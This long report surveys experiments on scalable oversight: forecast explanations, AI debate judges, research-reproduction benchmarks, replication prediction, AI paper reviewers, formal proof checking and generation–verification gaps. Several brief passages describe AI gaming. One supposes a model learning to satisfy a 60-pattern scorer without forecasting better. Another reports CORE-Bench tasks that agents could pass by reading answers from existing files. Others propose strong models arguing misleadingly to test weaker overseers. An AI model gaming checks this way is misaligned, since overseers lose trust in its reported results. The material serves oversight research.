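Evidence about oversight has to come from experiments in which someone judges forecasts or arguments before learning the truth. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how much an overseer can learn from a forecaster's written reasons. They used 55,463 human forecasts from a 2011–2015 geopolitical tournament. A language model, usually GPT-4o, scored each explanation for 60 patterns, such as using statistics on similar past events or showing signs of extreme confidence. A statistical model then combined these scores into one.

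The score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast relative to other recent forecasts of the same event, so it explained less than 4% of the variation in that accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.51 for a forecaster's average accuracy over a season, where luck matters less. The score was better at identifying poor forecasters than at distinguishing the very best.

On the forecasts that people had also rated, human ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the automatic score. People strongly preferred long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic score, because the researchers had fitted it to outcomes and the raters had no such training. In a separate study of events after the language model's knowledge cutoff, people's ratings were about as informative as the automatic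 score about single forecasts, but again less informative about forecasters.

Nobody in these tournaments wrote explanations to score well with the language model. But a model trained to score well on the 60 patterns could learn to mention past statistics and express suitable doubt without forecasting any better.

Other experiments let models criticise each other's forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model then read all three forecasts and explanations, reviewed the arguments and updated its own forecast. The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast.

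| Group | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of a model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of a model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Different models improved by about 4%, whereas copies of one model did not improve, perhaps because they made the same mistakes. The evidence is weak, since with four independent comparisons there is a 7% chance that luck alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.017 or lower. The test also had too few questions to reliably detect effects of this size. Given how much the changes varied between questions, it would have needed about 270 questions for the improvement in the first row and about 910 for the one in the second.

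In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from different companies discuss who would win each group and each knockout match of the 2026 football World Cup before the matches took place. The probabilities the models agreed on had a lower (better) Brier score than the average of their separate forecasts. The test covered only 44 events, all from one tournament.

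Both experiments are closer to teamwork than to oversight. The models had similar abilities and were all instructed to find the right answer, and none had to judge a stronger system that might try to mislead it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) comes closer to that situation, though it used ten scientific and technological discoveries instead of forecasts. Human and AI judges decided which of two debaters was defending the correct answer, and the experiment controlled for judges who already knew it. People became more accurate after the debate, but weaker AI judges mostly did not, and in some settings they became less accurate.

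Researchers could run the same test on forecasts. A strong model would argue for its own probability estimate in half of the cases and for a misleading one in the rest. A weaker judge would give a probability before and after reading the argument, and the outcomes would show whether reading it had helped. By the calculations above, such a test would need several hundred questions, which automatic question writing now makes feasible.

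### Predicting an evaluator's judgement

Many important questions have no event that settles them, but people can still forecast what a trusted evaluator would conclude after investigating them. An early experiment with human forecasters tried this on Foretold, an online prediction platform. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books, chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate had been more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe's.

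Forecasters predicted how accurate she would judge each claim to be after about 45 minutes of research. Their pay depended partly on how much they improved on the group's combined prediction. She then investigated eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. Because the forecasters did not know which claims she would investigate, they had a reason to take care over all of them. The same incentive would remain if she checked only ten of 100 claims.

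The combined prediction of 19 forecasters, recruited from communities interested in forecasting, scored about as well as someone who gives a 70% probability to a claim that proves true. A group of online crowd workers scored about as badly as someone who gives such a claim 5%, as did Van Nostrand's own first guesses, which she made in three minutes per claim. The forecasters' predictions cost about 20% more than her own research and yielded roughly 73% as much information per unit of money.

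The result may be inflated, because Van Nostrand read the sources and arguments that the forecasters had collected, with their opinions removed, before reaching her verdicts. This probably helped her research, but it also gave the forecasters some influence over the verdicts they were predicting. Ten claims and one evaluator are also too few to show how well the method works in general.

More importantly, the forecasts were scored against Van Nostrand's judgement rather than an event. A forecaster who knew that she would make a particular mistake would have scored higher by predicting it than by predicting the truth. The method can extend a good evaluator's judgement to far more questions than that person could investigate, but, as with sandwiching, the quality of that judgement limits the results.

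## Research claims that can be rerun, replicated or formally checked

Unlike forecasts, which resolve on a known date, research claims stay unresolved until someone checks them. Researchers can check them in four main ways, which take different amounts of work and establish different things.

### Four checks

| Check | What the checker starts from | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
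|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | The original code and data | The code produces the result | Mistakes in the code, the data or the design |
| Rebuilding | The paper's description | Someone else's code gives the same result | Flaws in the design or in shared data |
| Repeating with new data | The original design | The finding is not peculiar to one sample | Flaws in the design, or the interpretation |
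| Checking a proof by computer | A proof in a formal language | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | The formal statement may not be the intended one |

The usual names for these checks are confusing. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* uses "reproducibility" for rerunning the same analysis on the same data and "replicability" for testing the same question with new data. But AI researchers often call rebuilding "replication" too.

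A research claim can pass when the original analysis is rerun but fail when someone rebuilds it from the data. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt was above 90% of national income. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not rebuild this figure from public data. Rerunning the original spreadsheet would have given the same figure, which was wrong partly because a formula left out five countries. Herndon and two colleagues calculated that the high-debt economies had grown by an average of 2.2% a year.

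A rerun can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. CORE-Bench, a benchmark for rerunning papers' code, had to drop one paper because that paper's code downloaded data from a web address that no longer worked.

Research claims are usually less likely to hold up when tested with new data than when the original analysis is rerun. Western University reports that most results in the social and behavioural sciences can be reproduced when the data and code are available. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, mostly with new data, and found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 claims (55%).

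### Rerunning code with CORE-Bench

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents can rerun published research. It uses 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from CodeOcean, a website where researchers share code that others can run. At the hardest of three levels, the agent gets the code, the data and a short instruction file. The agent must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy after ten rounds of training. It passes only if every answer is right.

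The researchers produced the labels by running each paper's code by hand three times. An answer counts as correct if it falls within the range expected for another run, based on those three. The researchers never compared the output with the numbers printed in the paper, so a pass shows only that the agent ran the code properly.

The best agent passed 21% of CORE-Bench's hardest tasks in 2024. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 78% using Anthropic's Claude Code software, and 95% after the benchmark's team corrected its grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that when all three manual runs gave exactly the same number, the predicted range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. Other questions had more than one valid interpretation. Nobody had noticed these problems while agents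 were failing most tasks for other reasons.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then went through the agents' logs and found 20 tasks in which an agent could get the right answer without running anything, for example by reading it from a results file already in the folder. They also found 15 tasks with wrong answers, faulty questions or other errors. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agent passed all of them and the next four passed 97.4%. Agents also did well on 19 tasks mostly from other fields, such as physics and economics.

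The agents judged their own work poorly. Five agents passed 93% of the tasks in repeated runs but, when asked afterwards, reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so an overseer could not have used it to decide which results to inspect.

Nadgir and colleagues also compared people working with and without an agent. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, half of them with an agent. Sessions without the agent took 2.1 times as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit. The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. However, the researchers had no verified answers for these papers, so they could measure speed but not whether people noticed when the agent was wrong.

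CORE-Bench is also a weak test of oversight because all its papers are known to run correctly, so no agent ever has to report that a result fails to reproduce. REPRO-Bench, described in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), includes papers that reproduce badly and has agents grade each one from 1 to 4. This task is much harder, and the best agent in *PaperRepro* (2026) gave the right grade to 50.9% of 112 papers, with accuracy ranging from 75% at the easiest level to 33% at the hardest.

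### Rebuilding results with PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets agents the harder task of replicating 20 machine learning papers without access to the original code. The agent reads the paper and writes its own programs, including a script that runs the rest. The researchers then run that script on a fresh machine, so that the agent gets no credit for results it typed in.

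To measure how much of a paper an agent had rebuilt, Starace and colleagues wrote a rubric for each paper together with one of its authors. Across all papers, the rubrics contain 8,316 small requirements, which a grader marks as met or not met. Some concern whether the code looks right, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. The agent's score is the weighted share of requirements it met.

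The rubric makes grading manageable, but someone still has to judge which results matter and how much credit to give for code that never ran. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid. Only 566 of the requirements, about 7%, concern whether a result matches the paper, although weighting can give them a larger share of the score.

Grading is also a matter of judgement. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a language model. For each requirement, they gave the model the paper, the rubric and the most relevant files, and it judged whether the attempt met the requirement. To test this grader, they marked attempts at five papers by hand and compared the verdicts. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 on F1, against 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of requirements the grader marked as met that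 really were met with the share of met requirements it identified. The larger o1 scored only 0.84 and cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini and an estimated $1,200 for a person.

The average does not show how well the grader does on particular kinds of work. Some agents averaged below 5%, but if the grader wrongly accepted 17% of unmet requirements in every attempt, even a nearly worthless attempt would score about 17%. The grader must therefore reject obviously missing work fairly reliably. Its mistakes are probably concentrated in attempts that look plausible, and better agents produce more of those. Starace and colleagues had not tested the grader on attempts designed to fool it and list this as future work.

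In 2025, the best agent in Starace and colleagues' main test scored 21.0%. They also recruited people who had, or were working towards, doctorates in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

Recent scores are far higher, but they come from an easier version of the test. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. The team used PaperBench Code-Dev, in which nobody runs the code and the grader judges only whether it looks right. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one, and its scores on individual papers were only weakly related between the two versions. Qwen's grader was Claude Opus 4.6, which Starace and colleagues had not tested. The benchmark's papers date from 2024, so newer models may also have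 seen the original code in training.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to what current agents can do. Its 93 tasks come from fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, and each took experts about ten hours to prepare. Agents have to use each field's specialised simulation software, and the researchers rerun every submission from scratch before grading it. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 59%, but it exceeded 90% on only 13 tasks. On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents reached 90%.

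| Test | Early result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | 21% (2024) | 100% on the corrected version (2026) |
| PaperBench, code only | 43% (2025) | 93% (2026) |
| PaperBench, full | 21% in the main test (2025) | |
| *PaperBenchX*, average score | | 59% (2026) |
| *PaperBenchX*, tasks scoring above 90% | | 14% (2026) |

Most of the marks that agents lost in *PaperBenchX* were for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. On average, agents earned about 62% of the marks for building the model and for running it, but only 43% for this last stage. Even when an agent earned at least 80% on both earlier stages, it reached the 90% threshold only 17% of the time. A simulation can run without an error message and still represent the wrong antenna, and an overseer who checked only that the code ran would miss this. The grades again depend partly on a language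 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the systems under test.

*ReplicatorBench* (2026) has agents repeat social science studies with new data. Its labels come from the plans and reports of people who had already repeated those studies, so an agent that made a different but defensible choice could lose marks, as it could under a rubric.

### Predicting results before seeing them

Predicting the result of checking a claim takes minutes, even when the check takes months. As with forecasts, the result later serves as the label.

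Anna Dreber and colleagues set up prediction markets on psychology studies that other researchers were about to repeat, and reported the results in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015). Participants traded contracts that would pay $1 if the replication succeeded, so a price of 70 cents implied about a 70% chance of success. Of the 41 replications that were finished in time, 16 succeeded. The market price was on the correct side of 50 cents for 29 of the 41, or 71%. A survey of the traders before the markets opened was right 58% of the time.

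This evidence is weaker than it first seems, because predicting that every replication would fail would have been right for 25 of the 41 (61%), only four fewer than the market. The traders were also too optimistic, since prices averaged about 55 cents but only 39% of the replications succeeded.

SCORE, a larger programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, has since studied the same problem and produced the 274 replications described above. According to The New York Times (2026), a DARPA official wondered whether AI could predict how trustworthy a study is. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) lists prediction by people and machines among the programme's subjects. *Across the social sciences, half of research doesn’t replicate* (2026), a news report in the journal Science, says there is no reliable way to tell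 in advance which findings will fail to replicate.

Language models have done better at predicting the original results of experiments. For BrainBench, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and had experts write a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. The task was to pick the original. Models chose the version to which they assigned a higher probability and were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for neuroscientists.

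AI research is another source of such questions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two competing ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models were no better than chance, even with a tool that searched for related papers. A model the researchers had trained on earlier results was right 77% of the time. On questions about language processing, it scored 64% and human experts scored 49%.

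That last comparison is useful for research on oversight because the experts could not tell which idea would win, a model could to some extent, and the experiments gave an answer that depended on neither. Researchers could show experts the model's prediction and reasons, and measure whether the experts then did better than 49%. As in the test suggested for forecasts, the model would sometimes argue for the wrong side.

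Later work suggests that knowledge of earlier experiments matters more than general ability. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), from Amazon and several universities, used over 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving models lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. This could help more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning. When the models chose which experiments to run, lessons from the same setting raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and lessons from other settings raised it by 11.6%. Producing the records took more than 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, or roughly 65 hours per record.

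Labels drawn from public rankings of AI systems are easier to obtain but less reliable, because they may repeat mistakes in the rankings. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used such labels to train small models that predicted results at least as well as leading models.

### Controls for memorised results

A model trained on a paper may recall its result instead of predicting it. Researchers have several ways to guard against this.

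The simplest approach is to use results that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, as Wen and colleagues did for their main test. Checking the publication date alone isn't enough, because many papers circulate as preprints for months before formal publication, and researchers may discuss results even earlier.

Unpublished results are a safer test because a model is less likely to have memorised them. Wen and colleagues also tested their model on unpublished projects, where it was right 64% of the time, compared with 77% on published work. Memorisation could explain part of the drop, but the unpublished ideas were also of a different kind, and some of them came from an AI system.

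Luo and colleagues tested whether the models themselves had memorised the abstracts. Memorised text is much more predictable to a model than its content would suggest, so they compared each abstract's predictability with how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. They found no sign of memorisation. This kind of test can miss a model that has learned a study's finding from a summary or a news article without memorising the abstract's wording.

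The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they must have been using the background and methods, not just recognising the edited text. Comparisons of research ideas need a similar check. Papers usually report that their own new method beat the older ones, so a model could score well by picking whichever idea sounds newer or more complicated. Wen and colleagues tested their model on altered descriptions and found that it did not depend on such cues.

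### AI reviewers and papers with known errors

To test whether AI reviewers can find real mistakes in papers, researchers need papers in which someone has already found one. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged or that a retraction notice described. The errors range from faulty proofs to duplicated images.

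The best model in the original test, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the unmatched reports may have been correct, because a retraction notice usually describes the error that led to the retraction and omits smaller ones. A model can also point to the right theorem for the wrong reason. SPOT therefore recommends that experts review what the models report.

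Newer models find more of the errors in SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used the 26 SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science that had errors in equations or proofs. With a single request, a model found more than half of the 29 errors. The paper compares this with the earlier result of 21.1%, but that figure covered all of SPOT, including the image errors, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of papers. The notices describing the errors had also been public for a year or more, so a newer model may have read some of them in training.

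The Google paper concludes that if the preprint server arXiv had run such a check on every submission, it would have caught more than half of these errors beforehand. Authors would also have had to recognise the correct warning among the false ones. All 26 papers contained a serious error, so the test did not measure how often the tool flags a sound paper. Suppose 2% of submissions have a serious error, and such a tool catches 55% of these but also flags 20% of the sound papers. Of 1,000 submissions, it would correctly flag 11 and wrongly flag 196. Authors who had looked into a few false alarms might well ignore the remaining warnings.

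SPOT contains only errors that people eventually noticed, so it measures whether AI can find such errors faster. It provides little evidence about errors that people keep missing, which are the main concern when AI does the research. Planted errors have a similar limitation.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Measuring false alarms requires papers that are known to be sound. Mathematics can supply them, because a computer can check a complete proof. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it sounds.

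In most of mathematics, however, readers judge a proof first and a formal check comes later, if at all. Both stages can be seen in the 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the 722 came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean. For the other 400 or so, mathematicians had to read the argument or formalise it themselves.

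The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many of the manuscripts are wrong. They count only the errors that people found and OpenAI accepted within a day, and a subtle gap in a long proof can take years to find. A formal check catches a sign error in an argument because the next step would no longer follow.

A formal check leaves several things to readers, most importantly whether the formal statement means what the author intended. For example, an author may want to prove that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. If the author writes "p or p + 2 is prime" instead of "p and p + 2 are prime", the statement follows at once from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, but it would not show that there are infinitely many such pairs.

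Errors in definitions can be harder to see. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. An author who doesn't know these conventions may write a statement that is true in cases where they thought it had no meaning. A theorem can also rest on conditions that nothing satisfies, so that any conclusion follows. Readers should also check whether the code assumes extra axioms or leaves a step unproved, both of which Lean can list.

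Even when the code is right, the written explanation may describe a different argument, and someone still has to decide whether the result is new or interesting. But formal checking reduces how much people have to judge. A reader who trusts Lean can skip a 100-page proof and concentrate on the statement and definitions, which may fill only a page or two.

This makes mathematics a good place to test overseers. Researchers could give them the written manuscripts without the code, ask how likely each proof is to be correct, and score the answers against formal checks. A wrong proof cannot pass the check, so if the test contained only manuscripts with working code, every label would be "correct" and an overseer who approved everything would get a perfect score. The test also needs faulty proofs, such as earlier drafts in which an attempt at formalisation exposed a mistake. A failed attempt alone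 does not show that a proof is faulty, since the formalisation may only have been too difficult. The question for overseers has to be about the proof rather than the theorem, because a true theorem can have a faulty proof.

### Completed research as test material

To study research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute propose using research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, because its results are known. The researchers who did that work had to decide which experiment to run, how much to trust a result and what it implied, and later work showed how some of those decisions turned out.

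They suggest several experiments. In one, an agent receives a finished project's notes, code and meeting records up to some point and continues the project, and researchers compare its work with what people did. In another, non-experts work with agents on a problem that has already been solved. The researchers vary how the team divides and reviews the work to see which arrangement most often reaches the correct result. They also suggest training older, weaker models on different kinds of easy task and testing them on completed research. Older models have earlier training cutoffs, so more finished projects are new to them.

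The same material could test an overseer directly. For example, a training method might seem to make a model more honest until a later experiment shows that the model had only learned to recognise the test. The overseer would see the project's record up to the first result, along with an agent's argument that the method works, and estimate how likely the finding is to hold up. The later experiment would provide the label. The early result should have held up in half of the projects, so that an overseer who doubts every result does no better than chance.

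Such a test would be closer to real research than a four-option multiple-choice question, and the model could not know the project's outcome. But the supply of projects is limited, and each new generation of models makes some of them unusable. The record also covers only the experiments people ran, so if an agent recommends a different one, nobody knows whether it would have worked better.

The label may be wrong, especially if it comes from a replication, where the result depends on what counts as success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* compared 13 ways of judging whether a replication succeeded, and the estimated success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. An overseer could therefore score well under one definition and badly under another with the same verdicts.

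A failed replication is also weaker evidence than it seems. The replications in that project were large, with a median chance of 99.6% of detecting an effect of the size originally reported. But first reports tend to give inflated effect sizes, because journals prefer striking results. An effect has a 99.6% chance of passing the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors if it is 1.96 + 2.65 = 4.61 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is half as large, it is only 2.31 standard errors from zero, and the chance of detecting it falls to about 64%.

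Suppose half of the claims are true, with effects half as large as reported, and the rest describe effects that don't exist. True claims would fail to replicate 36% of the time. False claims would produce a significant result in the original direction 2.5% of the time by chance, and so would fail 97.5% of the time. About 27% of the failures would concern true claims, but only about 4% of the successes would concern false ones. An overseer who correctly defended a true claim would often be marked wrong, so researchers should repeat the important replications that fail or score overseers on the estimated size of the effect.

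The claims that someone has checked are also not a random sample. CORE-Bench started with 5,090 code packages and kept 90, all of which ran in under 45 minutes. PaperBench excludes papers that need new human participants, several linked machines or closed models, and 20 of the 42 authors it approached agreed to help. SCORE repeated only positive findings. Each choice suits its purpose, but together they favour claims that are clear, easy to test and well documented.

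Suppose an overseer is right about 90% of the claims that researchers can afford to check and 60% of the others. If 30% of all claims are affordable to check, its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%, but a test on only those claims would show 90%. When researchers know how likely each claim was to be selected, they can correct for this bias by giving more weight to the kinds that were rarely chosen. Weighting can't correct for claims that had no chance of selection, such as those that would take ten years to test. For claims that are only expensive to check, the best remedy is to choose a small random sample and check every claim in it, even the inconvenient ones.

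## How the advantage of checking over producing varies between kinds of task

Critique, debate and best-of-N selection all rely on a generation–verification gap, meaning that a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. The size of this gap varies widely, partly because of the tasks themselves and partly because of how researchers measured it.

### Answering, recognising and explaining on one scale

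Saunders and colleagues put a model's recognition and critique on the same scale as its answering. They had the model use either recognition or critique to choose among its own attempts, and measured how much its answers improved.

For questions with a right answer, the improvement is easy to calculate. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p and writes two independent answers. If both are right or both are wrong, it doesn't matter which one it keeps. If only one is right, the model picks it with probability q. Then

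accuracy after selection = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

gain over a single answer = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

Suppose a model writes two independent answers to a question and then picks one, and that when exactly one is right, it picks that one 80% of the time. Picking raises its accuracy by 15 percentage points if each answer has a 50% chance of being right, but by only about 5 points if that chance is 10% or 90%. The gain from checking can therefore differ greatly between two tasks even if the model recognises right answers equally well on both.

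Summarization has no single right answer, so raters compared the selected summary with an ordinary one, which was itself one of the two candidates. A perfect selector would pick the ordinary summary half the time, which counts as half a win, and a better one the other half. Its win rate would be ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 75%. With N candidates, the highest possible win rate is 1 − 1/(2N).

The artificial tasks included addition, 3-SAT (finding true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions) and RACE (multiple-choice reading questions). On every task that the models could do at all, both recognition and critique led to better answers than a single attempt. On summaries, recognition beat critique by about the same amount at every model size. Recognition also did better on 3-SAT, but critique did better on addition and RACE.

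That last result is possible because someone checks the critiques, even though a model that can explain a fault can presumably also recognise it. In the artificial tasks, a program checked them without error. A right answer has no real fault, so the program rejected every criticism of it. If a model finds the fault in the wrong answer with probability h, and a coin toss decides otherwise, the right answer wins with probability h + (1 − h)/2. With a model that finds only 40% of faults, the right answer would win 70% of the time. Saunders and colleagues expect this effect to be small for very capable models, and regard it as a real benefit of having a person check the critiques. People sometimes accept bad critiques, however, so the benefit would be smaller with a person checking than with the program.

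The discriminator may have had an advantage on summaries that didn't come from detecting faults it could explain. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could recognise a writer's style and predict a low rating because that writer's summaries usually get criticised.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. The share in which raters found nothing wrong rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. The models' ability to criticise their own work improved even faster. With the help of model critiques, raters found planted flaws 45% of the time, up from 27% without them. The share of the raters' criticisms that were valid hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it), so they were not simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

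### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

*The Future of Facts* argues that researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for at least three things. A factual gap is the difference between recalling something and recognising it, as when a person can't remember a name but can pick it out of a list. A computational gap exists when a solution takes more work to find than to check. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising good work and producing it. Few of the many people who can tell that Shakespeare wrote well can write like him.

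Researchers can measure factual and computational gaps against a correct answer, but only factual gaps are easy to trace to particular pieces of training text, because a model's ability to reason seems to draw on a huge number of scattered examples. Aesthetic gaps are hard to measure objectively and even harder to trace.

Most computer scientists believe that some problems are inherently harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. This belief concerns the best possible methods, which a particular model may not have learned. *Mind the Gap* (2024) illustrates the difference with 4 × 4 sudokus. Some models raised their accuracy by 50% to 300% by checking their own solutions, a larger improvement than on mathematics problems. Smaller models seem to have gained little, although a few simple rules are enough to check a sudoku. The paper suggests, after the fact and without a test,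 that most models have seen mathematics being checked in their training data but not sudokus.

### How a factual gap opens and closes

*The Future of Facts* directly tested the effect of training by using 150 invented facts that no model had seen, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. AI models wrote ten sentences stating each fact, and eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were then trained on these sentences. After each pass through the text, the trained models had to recall each fact and judge whether proposed answers were right or wrong.

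Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them. This gap between recognition and recall closed with further training in most models, but it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller ones. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts its training text, fell steadily, with no visible change when the gap opened or closed.

Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences. The models' ability to recall the invented facts collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and then stabilised, at a higher level in larger models.

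In a third experiment, they replaced the answer in every original sentence with a new one and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked for it, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was now false, and real news often omits this too. The usual advantage of checking is therefore reversed for outdated claims, because a model may give the current answer when asked and still approve the old one. An overseer that checks claims from memory could miss such errors.

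GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed similar patterns on real stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. These receive very different amounts of coverage. The models could neither recall nor recognise the least-covered facts. They could recognise but not recall facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for facts with plenty of coverage.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of the scores. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, an average of 84%. Comparing 50% with 84% overstates the advantage of checking, because guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right but almost never produces a correct score. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its average on yes/no questions is k + (1 − k)/2. An average of 84% implies that k is 68%, so the gap falls from 34 points to 18.

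These results seem to conflict with an earlier one from *Mind the Gap*, which, according to *The Future of Facts*, found no gap when Qwen-2 models answered factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. *The Future of Facts* suggests that the models had seen these facts often enough for the gap to close. This explanation fits the experiments with invented facts, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the Natural Questions result.

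The conflict could also come from how the papers measured the advantage. *Mind the Gap* had models select among their own answers, while *The Future of Facts* showed them correct answers from an outside source. If a model never produces the right answer, p is zero and selecting among its answers can't help, even if the model would recognise the right one when shown it. Researchers could test this explanation by showing Qwen-2 the correct answers to the questions it got wrong, to see whether it recognises them.

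### Proofs labelled step by step

Mathematical proofs are a harder test of checking, because a single unsupported step can invalidate pages of correct work. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of which called for open-ended answers such as proofs. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked 42% of the steps as wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

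GPT-5 was the best of 29 checkers, with an average accuracy on correct and wrong steps of 86.5%. Weak checkers accepted almost every step. Llama 3.3 70B's reported averages imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Even Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted a proof step that made a general claim after showing it for only one value.

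Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote solutions check their own work. For most problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, and they conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. This comparison overstates how well the models check. If a model wrote a solution with half its steps wrong, then accepted 98% of the correct steps and caught 10% of the wrong ones, it would judge 54% of the steps correctly. It would count as better at checking than at solving, despite missing nine out of ten errors.

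The form of the question also mattered. Pandit and colleagues asked checkers to name the first wrong step and, separately, to label every step, which also shows where the first error is. They scored both versions with an average of accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions that penalises a checker for doing badly on either. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52 to 63 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45 to 34. Longer reasoning helped, but taking a majority vote over several quick attempts did not.

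One specialised checker, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78 on ProcessBench but only 37 on *Hard2Verify*, a newer test of the same skill. *Hard2Verify* has harder problems, more proofs and solutions written by stronger models, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed to the drop. The source of the labels doesn't explain it, because people labelled the solutions in both tests.

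### A second model as the checker

An overseer usually checks another system's work, not its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) studies a way for one model to check another's answer using little compute. The second model reads the answer without generating any text, and the answer counts as surprising if that model assigns its words low probabilities. A surprising answer is more likely to be wrong. The method's score is the chance that a random wrong answer is more surprising than a random right one, so guessing scores 50%.

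On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the more accurate a checker was relative to the writer, the better it did (correlation 0.63, p = 0.03). There was no detectable relationship on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions (0.12, p = 0.71), or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (−0.22, p = 0.43). Gorbett and Jana conclude that on MMLU a checker from a different model family is enough, while on TriviaQA the checker needs knowledge that the writer lacks.

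The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Judging by the p-values, each correlation rests on only about 12 to 15 pairs of models. With 12 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value between about −0.5 and 0.65, a range that includes the TriviaQA result. If capability made no difference on any of the three, there would be a 9% chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. Gorbett and Jana also did not test checkers weaker than the writer, which is the most important case for scalable oversight.

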